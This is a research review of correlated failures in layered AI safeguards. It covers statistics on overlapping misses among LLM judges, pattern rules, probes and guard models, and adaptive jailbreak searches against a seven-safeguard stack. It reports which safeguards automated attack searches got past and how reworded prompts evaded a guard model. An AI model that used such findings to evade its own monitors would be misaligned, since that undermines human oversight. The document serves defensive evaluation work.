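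**Common training data.** Two classifiers can learn the same false pattern from the same examples. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that guard models trained on datasets with the same labelling imbalance shared a blind spot, which guards trained on a differently built dataset mostly lacked. This difference helps to rule out input difficulty as the cause, because inherently hard inputs should defeat both groups. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied models that make decisions about people. They divided the rate at which every model failed the same person by the rate expected if the models failed independently, which is the product of their individual failure rates. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio.

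Developers often build different guard models by fine-tuning the same language model, which may pass its weaknesses on to all of them. The evidence for this is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues found that a shared base model sometimes raised joint failure and sometimes didn't. Training a small classifier, or probe, on top of an unchanged base led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the base itself, so several probes stacked on one model might tend to fail together. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges to check labels for online shopping, and reported an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On the larger of two public leaderboards, models with the same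 base architecture or from the same company more often chose the same wrong answer.

Switching suppliers may not help much, though. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. On one test set, Hossain and colleagues measured an average φ of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. The average φ across all the leading models barely changed when they adjusted for how hard each item was for a group of smaller models. Difficulty for small models therefore doesn't explain the overlap, and the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

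Layers can miss the same dangerous action because they all lack the same context. A command to delete a database may be routine on a test server and disastrous on a live one, and layers that see only the command's text can't tell which it is. The case isn't hard for a layer that knows which server the command will run on, so researchers can test for this cause by supplying the missing facts and checking whether the misses disappear. Every check in Yang's main comparison judged actions with little or no information about their surroundings. In a side test on 87 dangerous actions, one judge's misses fell from seven to none when it was shown a human-written description of each action. This probably overstates the value of context, because the descriptions sometimes explicitly named the threat.

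If an operator gives every layer the same written policy and that policy leaves out a kind of harm, every layer can follow it correctly and still let that harm through. The inputs may be easy to recognise, and rewriting the policy would fix the misses without changing the classifiers. Similarly, a flaw in the specification given to all the students could have caused the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson considered this unlikely, because an earlier experiment had already exposed the specification's ambiguities.

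The effect of input difficulty is hard to separate from other causes of joint misses. One method is to score each input by how many other layers miss it, then check whether a pair of layers still fails together more often than expected among inputs with similar scores. Yang tried this on pairs of language-model judges. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on which other layers supplied the scores and what counted as a miss. Yang concludes that the data can't determine difficulty's share. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* instead scores difficulty by how often attacks succeed when the model has no safeguards.

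Difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee define it, depends on which layers are used to measure it. If those layers were all trained on the same flawed dataset, inputs in its blind spots will look hard. Adding layers trained on other data could make the same inputs look easier and the shared dataset look like a more important cause of the errors.

### Counting equivalent layers

An operator may want to know how many independent layers a stack is really worth. Yang defines the number of equivalent layers as

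ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, √(p₁p₂)). This is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. Two independent layers give 2. For two 10% layers with a φ of 0.4, the result is ln(0.046)/ln(0.1), or about 1.34. The difficulty example, with joint misses of 5.4%, gives 1.27.

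If the layers have equal miss rates and always miss the same inputs, the stack is worth 1 equivalent layer, the lowest possible value, or floor. With unequal rates, the floor is higher, at ln(smallest miss rate)/ln(g). For the layers that miss 5% and 20%, g is 10% and the floor is 1.30. With a φ of 0.4, they are worth 1.35 equivalent layers, almost the same as the two 10% layers, but the weaker layer adds very little. Yang therefore also reports how far a stack has moved from its floor towards full independence, which is 34% of the way for the two 10% layers and only 7% for the unequal pair.

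The number of equivalent layers measures how much the layers' errors overlap, but not how many harmful inputs get through. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful inputs count as two full equivalent layers, yet together they let through a quarter of those inputs.

Studies of judge panels often report a similar-sounding figure, the effective sample size, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) for n judges with average correlation φ. By this formula, the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was worth about 2.2 independent judges. The formula describes how much correlation reduces the value of averaging votes, so it doesn't give the chance that every judge is wrong. For two layers with a φ of 0.4, the effective sample size is 1.43 whatever their miss rates, while the number of equivalent layers is 1.34 if each misses 10% and 1.20 if each misses 1%.

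Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define a common-cause failure as several failures with one shared cause, and date the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Reliability engineers usually describe such failures with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its backups. If two layers each miss 10% of inputs and both miss the same 4.6%, the beta factor would be about 0.43. A common cause would then defeat both layers on about 4.3% of inputs, and coincidence would account for the remaining 0.3%.

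As overlap grows, the beta factor rises from 0 towards 1 and the number of equivalent layers falls. The beta factor doesn't give that number, but it can be used to predict how much another layer would help. In the simplest form of the model, the common cause disables every component at once, so a third layer with a 10% miss rate would reduce joint misses only from 4.6% to 4.3%. The difficulty model predicts a larger improvement, because a new layer still has some chance of catching a hard input.

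### The opposite effect on harmless traffic

The same identity applies to false positives, with false positive rates in place of miss rates and a separate φ for harmless inputs. Two layers may miss the same attacks but wrongly flag different harmless requests, or the reverse, so an operator has to measure both correlations.

When false positives overlap, the two layers wrongly flag fewer distinct requests but agree on more of them. A veto stack's false positive rate therefore falls, while a confirm stack's rises. For the earlier pair of layers, with 10% miss rates and 1% false positive rates, a φ of 0.4 on both kinds of traffic has these effects:

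| Rule | Misses, φ = 0 | Misses, φ = 0.4 | False positives, φ = 0 | False positives, φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1% | 4.6% | 1.99% | 1.59% |
| Confirm | 19% | 15.4% | 0.01% | 0.41% |

The confirm stack's false positives rise about fortyfold. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the stack would block about 4,060 harmless requests instead of 100, and about 2% of its blocks would be correct, down from 45%.

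## Do different kinds of layer miss different things?

Combining different kinds of layer is the obvious way to get layers that miss different inputs. Yang's October 2026 study of checks on AI agents' actions tests this idea most directly, because pattern rules and language-model judges assessed the same cases.

### Pattern rules and judges on the same actions

Yang used 1,119 written test actions from three collections. Of these, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed, and 180 should only trigger a warning and don't count towards the error rates. The layers were 174 pattern rules and four judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Nobody rewrote the actions to get past the layers.

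Each layer could answer allow, warn, block or review, where review means a human should decide. Allowing a dangerous action, or only warning about it, counts as a miss. Yang uses a lenient count, in which review verdicts are catches, and a strict count, in which they are misses because the layer hasn't stopped the action.

On the lenient count, the rules and Opus together missed 1.3% of dangerous actions, close to the 1.4% that independent errors would produce. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5%, so independent errors would have led them to miss 1.1% together. They actually missed 5.2% (29 of 560), nearly five times as many. The strict count shows the same contrast:

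| Stack | Dangerous actions missed by every layer (of 560) | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 35–53 | 1.22–1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and one Claude judge | 27–32 | 1.34–1.44 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 7–14 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

On this count, the rules combined with any single judge missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. On the lenient count, only the rules combined with GPT-5.5 did. The φ between the rules and a judge was at most 0.05, and none of those four correlations was statistically significant. Between two judges, φ ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, and all six correlations were significant.

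The overlap between layers was more stable than their accuracy. In the main run, Sonnet missed 95 dangerous actions on the lenient count. When Yang repeated the test with an older version of Sonnet and a slightly different set-up, the older version missed 21. But on the strict count, pairs of judges still counted as only 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers, while the rules combined with one judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18.

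### Where the contrast weakens

Finding no correlation does not show that two layers miss independently. Yang tested whether a miss by the rules changed the odds of a miss by a judge by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs passed, mainly because there were too few joint misses for a precise estimate. All four met a looser standard, a correlation coefficient (φ) below 0.3, but Yang rejected it because two judges whose misses were clearly related also met it.

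The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections, because their developers had tuned them on one and added rules after finding gaps with the other. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions on each. On the third collection, which covered cloud accounts, software supply chains and other areas the rules were not written for, they missed 52.9% (46 of 87). A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions the other layer misses, even if their errors are independent. On this collection, a stack of rules and one judge beat a pair of judges in only one of 12 comparisons on the strict count and in none on the lenient count.

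Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky command-line snippets from RedCode-Exec, another team's benchmark. Every layer missed most of them. The rules missed 431, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. With so many misses, the rules' misses overlapped with the judges' much more than on Yang's own collections. On a scale where 0% means complete overlap and 100% means independence, the rules paired with one judge scored 43% to 49%, compared with 86% to 110% on those collections. Pairs of judges still overlapped more, scoring 11% to 19%. Much of the overlap between rules and judges disappeared when Yang compared snippets of similar difficulty.

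It remains unknown how much of the judges' co-failure comes from hard inputs, because the estimate depends on which layers Yang used to measure difficulty. When Yang used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 53.9% of the excess joint misses on the lenient count and 61.8% on the strict count. Adding the rules lowered these shares to 31.8% and 48.1%, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, which Yang suspected might fool two judges at once, did so less often than plain commands, though this comparison rests on at most three joint misses per pair.

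All these results come from fixed test cases. Yang points out that an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

### What a layer adds to a stack

Developers usually report how accurate a layer is on its own. To test whether that predicts how much the layer adds to a stack, Yang took each possible set of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added layer caught. On the strict count, the rules caught 17 to 28 of these, depending on the set, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. The rules and the judges were about equally accurate on their own, with miss rates of 13.9% for the rules and 13.3% on average for the judges.

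Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services. It cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the full stack caught the same actions as before. Almost all of the improvement came on the third collection, where the four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught.

By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, but caught two or three that each set of three judges had missed. The full rule layer caught far more of the judges' misses, so a layer has to be reasonably effective as well as different. The cloud pack result shows that a layer can improve on its own test without improving the stack, but it comes from one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so it doesn't show that better rules are generally useless.

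These comparisons leave out false positives. On the second and third collections, the rules wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and none of the four main judges wrongly flagged more than one of those 17. If either the rules or one of these judges could veto an action, nearly all of the rules' false positives would add to the judge's. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, wrongly flagged six of the 17. All six were commands in areas such as network traffic and system monitoring that resembled data theft or probing.

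### When "send to a human" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 asked for human review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other layers did so on between 2 and 17. Whether those verdicts count as catches changed five of Yang's conclusions:

| Question | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| How often does GPT-5.5 miss a dangerous action? | 1.4%, against 10.5% for the next best judge | 9.8%, against 10.9% for the next best judge |
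| How strongly do its misses correlate with other judges' misses? | φ of 0.15–0.25 | φ of at least 0.33 |
| How many actions does it add to the three Claude judges? | 21 | 13 |
| How much is it worth with one Claude judge? | 1.40–1.57 equivalent layers | 1.34–1.44 |
| In how many of 12 comparisons on the second collection do rules and a judge clearly beat two judges? | 6 | 12 |

Yang describes all five conclusions as reversed, but some only became weaker or stronger. In each case the lenient count favoured GPT-5.5. For example, eight of the 21 actions that GPT-5.5 seemed to add to the Claude judges were requests for review.

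Whether a request for human review should count as a catch depends on what happens next. It should if a person reviews the action in time and stops it, but not if nobody is available and the action goes ahead. Yang had no data on human reviewers, who would also make mistakes and have limited time. Without a limit on reviews, a layer that sent every action to a human would have a lenient miss rate of zero, so a miss rate is hard to interpret unless the operator also reports how often the layer requests review.

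### Judges from different companies

A judge from another company added little independence in Yang's study. On the strict count, GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge counted as slightly more layers than two Claude judges, but GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older run with larger batches and no record of the model version. The DeepSeek judge gave a cleaner comparison because Yang logged the model behind every call. DeepSeek and any one of the other judges counted as 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers, about the same as two Claude judges, while DeepSeek and the rules counted as 1.83.

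Studies of language models in general also find that models from different companies share errors. Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These figures don't directly show how often guardrails fail together, because they leave out how often both models are wrong, and because a guardrail that must either block or allow has only one way to be wrong about a harmful request.

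*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so question difficulty probably explains little of this trend. Goel and colleagues warn that if people rely more on AI to oversee AI as models improve, the overseers may increasingly share blind spots.

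Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used a task closer to a guardrail's. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On items the models should have rejected, the errors of open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.60. After adjusting for capability and task, Li and Hai found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors on these items.

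The 0.60 is Li and Hai's estimate of the correlation between hidden, normally distributed scores that they assume the judges' votes depend on. It is usually higher than φ, the correlation between the votes themselves. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful inputs, a hidden correlation of 0.60 gives a φ of about 0.32, and 3.9% of harmful inputs get past both judges. The result is therefore similar to Yang's for pairs of judges.

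Running the same model repeatedly helped even less. Li and Hai ran each model three times with some randomness in its answers, and the typical hidden correlation between runs was 1.00. A majority vote over the three runs was barely better than a single run.

### Panels of judges

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families, but the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. By Yang's measure, the panel was worth about 2.6 equivalent layers.

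When the panel's judges all agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The average φ between judges from different families was 0.39, only 0.05 lower than within a family. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall average from 0.39 to 0.46. The correct answers were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

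*SynthAVE* is a partial counterexample. Its panel checked product descriptions with seven models, each using three different prompts. The 21 resulting judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, more often than any single judge. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts, so changing the model helped more than rewording the prompt. The 95.0% somewhat overstates the panel's accuracy, because human experts checked only the cases where the panel disagreed with the original label, plus a sample of 400 others, in which they overturned 12 labels.

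Combining strong and weak judges seems to make their errors more independent than combining judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where a judge has to pick the better answer. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The average correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was 0.07. Their unequal error rates explain part of this difference, since they would cap the correlation at roughly 0.5, but 0.07 is far lower.

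Adding weak judges to a panel can make its errors more varied, but weak judges also add errors of their own. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, but its accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading judges from different companies reached 93.3% without any small ones. On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, where the leading models were barely more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%.

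The number of votes needed for a decision can matter more than the correlation between judges. Li and Hai set this number for each panel according to the relative harm of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting an item. On items not used to set the number, this reduced the average loss by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four-fifths of the reduction came from accounting for the relative harm while assuming independent errors, and the rest came from modelling the correlations.

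### When a different design isn't enough

Yang's rules differ fundamentally from the judges because they contain no language model. Smaller differences in design may not be enough to make layers miss different things. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Decider, with three ordinary language-model judges at scoring essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text.

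The language-model judges usually repeated the decision models' most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts and checked the three judges' verdicts on them. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

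This matters for an escalation cascade, which sends only its uncertain cases to a costlier judge. The cascade can beat that judge only if the first stage is sometimes right where the judge is wrong. Even with thresholds chosen after seeing the answers, cascades that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points when the fallback was one of the three original judges. They did save money, often costing less than half as much as the best language-model judge.

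Shared training may explain some of the overlap. Decider is fine-tuned from Qwen, an open language model, and another language model labeled some of its training data. Jev's developers haven't disclosed its training data. The shared errors may also come from the written criteria, which left out conventions that human raters may have followed. The study concerned quality rather than safety, but it's a reason to doubt that a fine-tuned guard model and a prompted judge will miss different things just because one produces a score and the other writes text.

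Different kinds of scanner for agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, often disagree about which skills to flag, which might be a reason to combine them. *After the Party* (2026) compared a language model, a fixed code-analysis tool and VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), at least one of three similar scanners flagged 35,600 skills, and 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner.

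However, this is evidence about flags, not misses. When only one scanner flags a skill, either the others missed something or the flag is a false alarm. The language model was the only scanner to flag 15,874 of the skills in *After the Party*, and it rated nearly all the skills it flagged as suspicious rather than malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* provides better evidence of a real difference. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the skill registry had labelled malicious, while SkillSpector, a scanner that includes a language model, raised warnings about only 6.8% of them. Of the skills labelled merely suspicious, SkillSpector raised warnings about 75.3% and was the only scanner to flag 56.3%.

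## Seven safeguards tested against an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker changes the input in response to the defence, whereas Yang's test cases were fixed. Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, published in August 2026 and revised in November. The revision replaced most of the original figures and reversed one of the main conclusions.

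### The safeguards and the attack

Five of the seven safeguards can block a request:

- The likelihood filter flags text that a language model finds improbable, such as strings of random characters.
- The token-anomaly check flags text whose tokens look statistically unusual.
- The guard model, a version of Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters, checks both the request and the answer.
- The early probe reads the guarded model's activations about a quarter of the way through its computation.
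- The middle probe reads them about halfway through.

The other two safeguards change how the model answers and never block anything themselves. A refusal-priming prompt adds text that makes the model more likely to refuse. A perturbation vote makes several slightly altered copies of the request, gets an answer to each, and returns one from the majority, whether that majority complied or refused. The idea is that small changes will break a carefully tuned attack.

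Alotaibi and Ahmed chose this mix to compare safeguards and don't recommend it as a product. They set the thresholds of the filters and probes to flag about 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. The combined stack uses a veto rule.

Alotaibi and Ahmed mainly targeted Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small 2023 model, which refuses far more readily. For each of 100 harmful behaviours from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, they used an automated search to look for a prompt that would get past a given safeguard and make the model comply. The search tried a median of 720 candidates per behaviour. They ran every search three times with different random choices, and ran the same search against the model with no safeguard. An automated grader decided whether each answer was harmful.

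Without a safeguard, the search succeeded on 74% of attempts against Vicuna. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and the perturbation vote reduced it to 65%. With any of the other five, the success rate stayed between 72% and 75%, which is indistinguishable from having no safeguard.

These safeguards did block easier prompts. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from an older kind of attack that adds unnatural-looking text, but none of the 100 fluent prompts that the search produced. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 behaviours when they were worded plainly and none after the search reworded them. Tested only on plain harmful requests, this probe would have looked nearly as good as the guard model, which blocked 98.

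### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose one of the harmful behaviours is writing a phishing email. A search against the likelihood filter finds prompt A, which gets past the filter and produces the email. A separate search against the middle probe finds prompt B, which gets past the probe and also produces the email.

For phishing, the separate searches against the probe and the filter both succeeded, so the behaviour is reachable past each layer. But each layer might have blocked the prompt that got past the other, so there may be no single prompt that defeats both.

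To find out whether two layers miss the same input, a tester has to give both layers the same prompt and see whether it gets past each one. The formula that turns two miss rates and a correlation into a joint miss rate applies only to this question.

To get through the assembled stack, the attacker needs one prompt, C, that passes both the filter and the probe and also makes the model comply. Knowing A and B doesn't settle whether C exists. C may succeed against the stack where both A and B fail, or it may not exist even though each layer is easy to defeat separately.

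According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, researchers had confused these questions, so nobody had properly measured whether stacked safeguards fail on different inputs. They test the three questions separately, and in each test they record whether the attack produced a harmful answer, not just whether a layer missed the prompt. Their correlations therefore partly reflect the model's own tendency to comply, while Yang's compare only the layers' verdicts.

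### Two runs of the same attack already agree

For the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed listed which of the 100 behaviours the search had got past each safeguard, then calculated φ for every pair of lists. φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, which looks like strong evidence that those safeguards share weaknesses.

However, two searches can succeed on the same behaviours for reasons unrelated to safeguards. If a model will readily write phishing emails but almost never explain how to make a nerve agent, every search will tend to succeed on the first and fail on the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured how closely the three runs against the unprotected model agreed with one another. The φ values for the three pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. The φ for a pair of safeguards is evidence of a shared weakness only if it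 exceeds this level.

No pair's φ was clearly above 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs were above it and ten were below. The largest excess was 0.026, for the two probes, while the three control values differed from one another by up to 0.094. The 95% interval for a pair's φ was typically about 0.34 wide.

The safeguards' failures are correlated, with a φ of about 0.6, but the experiment doesn't show that the safeguards cause this overlap, because the same overlap appears without them.

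The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower φ values, between 0.01 and 0.11. These are weak evidence of diversity, because the attack succeeded so rarely against the guard model that φ could hardly be higher. With success rates of 3% and 72%, for example, the maximum is about 0.11, which is the value for the guard model and the likelihood filter. When the attack succeeded against the guard model on a behaviour, it almost always succeeded against the filter on that behaviour too.

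#### How much difficulty explains

Alotaibi and Ahmed then adjusted for each behaviour's difficulty, which they measured by how often the attack had succeeded on the unprotected model. This reduced the average φ among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. With only three runs, this measure of difficulty can take just four values (zero to three successes), so some of the remaining 0.171 may also be due to difficulty. With a statistical model that estimated each behaviour's difficulty from all the runs, with and without safeguards, the share was 83%.

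On Llama-2, the same adjustment reduced the average φ from 0.285 to 0.187, so difficulty accounted for only 34% of it. The share therefore depends on the model under attack, and an operator can't assume the 71% applies to another service.

The comparison with the control also failed on Llama-2. The attack on the unprotected model succeeded on only about 15 behaviours in 100, so a few successes more or less changed φ considerably. The three control values were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, the control was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. The third run lowered the control's average to 0.30, and eight pairs then exceeded it, though none by more than the control values differed from one another. A control based on a single pair of runs is therefore unreliable.

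### Why idle layers look perfectly correlated

To answer the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompts from all eight searches (one against each safeguard and one against the unprotected model) and gave all 800 to every safeguard. They also gave them to the model with no safeguard. The results on Vicuna were:

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked (of 800) | φ with no safeguard | Attack success |
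|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 | 74% |
| Early probe | 0 | 1.000 | 74% |
| Token-anomaly check | 7 | 0.981 | 73% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 0.942 | 71% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.645 | 71% |
| Perturbation vote | 0 | 0.440 | 57% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1% |

The likelihood filter, which examines the text, and the early probe, which examines the model's activations, had a φ of 1.000 with each other because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts or any of the model's answers. Both therefore had the same record of harmful answers as the model itself. The φ alone doesn't show that they share every weakness.

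The apparent correlation came from counting harmful answers. If the records had shown only whether each layer missed a prompt, each layer's record would have been all misses, and φ would have been undefined.

If a safeguard's results have a φ near 1 with those of the unprotected model, the safeguard has almost no effect on which attacks succeed. For 18 of the 21 pairs of safeguards, the pair's φ was within 0.04 of the smaller of the two safeguards' φ values with the unprotected model. In the other three pairs, both safeguards changed the results substantially, and the difference was at most 0.055. The correlations between safeguards therefore mostly reflected how active each one was at its chosen threshold.

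The same thing can make attacks look more transferable than they are. With the guard model excluded, prompts succeeded 72% of the time against the safeguard they were developed for and 70% against the others. Most of these safeguards gave the search nothing to adapt to, so the similar rates don't show that an attack on one defence carries over to the rest.

A layer can also block many prompts and still protect very little. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its φ with no safeguard was 0.965. The model would have refused nearly all the prompts it blocked anyway. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295, but its φ with no safeguard was 0.520, so it stopped prompts that would have worked.

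These results on shared prompts come from a single run on each model, so they lack the repeated control available for the first question.

### What got through the assembled stack

For the third question, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search against whole stacks. They compared the result with a prediction based on the separate attacks, which counts a behaviour as reachable only if the search had reached it past every member. The results on Vicuna, over 300 attempts for each stack, were:

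| Stack | Attack success, measured | Predicted from separate attacks | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly check and perturbation vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

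The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 for the guard model alone. This difference is too small to show whether the other six safeguards added any protection, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the stack without the guard model.

Those six safeguards together did better (57%) than the best of them alone (65%). But the prediction from the separate attacks was 47%, so less than half of the expected improvement occurred. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. By contrast, Luo and Han (*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, 2026) tested combinations of 15 defences on the same 100 behaviours, with a fixed number of attempts for each type of attack, and found that well-chosen combinations made models much safer with little loss of usefulness.

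In all five stacks without the guard model, more got through than predicted from the separate attacks, and each difference was statistically significant. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, which separate tests can't reveal. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the search is partly random, and the prediction counts a behaviour as safe if any one of several separate searches happened to fail.

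Two safeguards that do nothing show how large this effect can be. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded in 74% of attempts, and success in two runs had a φ correlation of 0.62. Both runs would therefore succeed on about 67% of behaviours (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). That would be the predicted success rate against a stack of the two safeguards, but the actual rate would be 74%. The difference of seven percentage points is about the same as the gaps of 7 to 9 points measured for the four pairs. The prediction for six safeguards requires six searches to succeed on the same behaviour, which should lower it further.

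For safeguards that only block, a perfect search couldn't produce this kind of gap. Any prompt that got past the whole stack would also get past each safeguard alone, so the search would have found it there too. Interactions may still contribute to the result for six safeguards, two of which change how the model answers. Whatever the cause, combining the results of separate attacks made the stack look safer than it was.

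On Llama-2, the search found no way past the full stack in 300 attempts, though a longer search might have. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with the 1.3% predicted from attacks on each safeguard separately. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the stack without the guard model was again no better than its best single safeguard.

The Llama-2 results also show how much a measured success rate depends on the search. The search succeeded 15% of the time against the unprotected model and 50% of the time against the perturbation vote, mostly because the second search found stronger prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave those prompts to the unprotected model, 42% of them worked, compared with 53% behind the perturbation vote. The original 15% had therefore understated what an attacker could achieve against the unprotected model.

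### The guard model against a second attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the tests on Vicuna with a second automated search, which used a different method to propose new wordings. It tried a median of only 24 candidates per behaviour, a thirtieth as many as the first. As might be expected, it was less successful against the unprotected model and six of the seven safeguards. The guard model was the exception:

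| Safeguard | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation vote | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |

The guard model let through about six times as many attacks from the second search as from the first, even though the second search had a smaller budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the wording of the prompts. The guard model classified the first search's prompts as jailbreak attempts but often classified the second search's prompts as harmless.

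They note that 81% of the second search's attempts failed against the guard model, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard model seems to have added little protection against this attack. The refusal-priming prompt, which had made no difference to the first search, gave the lowest success rate in the second. An operator who had tested only the first attack would probably have kept the guard model and removed the refusal-priming prompt.

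This also changes how to interpret the full stack's 2%, which was measured against the first attack. The guard model provided almost all of the protection in that test, so a new kind of attack that evades the guard model will also evade the full stack unless the other safeguards catch it.

The conclusion about pairs held up better. Two runs of the second search against the unprotected model correlated with an average φ of 0.30. Only one of the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model exceeded this, by 0.03. Difficulty accounted for 48% of the association, which falls between the two models' figures under the first attack.

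### Refusals that no single layer caused

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave the safeguards 100 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to one of the harmful behaviours. They counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked the request or the model declined it. With no safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of the 100. With one safeguard added, the number ranged from 8, for the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly check, to 39, for the refusal-priming prompt. It was 26 with either the guard model or the middle probe.

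When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. If their refusals had been independent, the total would have been about 81, so the safeguards overlapped considerably. Part of this overlap came from the model, which refuses eight of the prompts by itself. Those eight count as refusals for every safeguard, and setting them aside lowers the expected total to about 68.

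Under the veto rule, the assembled stack should have refused only the 60 prompts that its members had refused separately. It refused 83, including all 60 of those and 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The number was the same in all three repeats, so random search can't explain this gap, although it could explain the gap in attack success.

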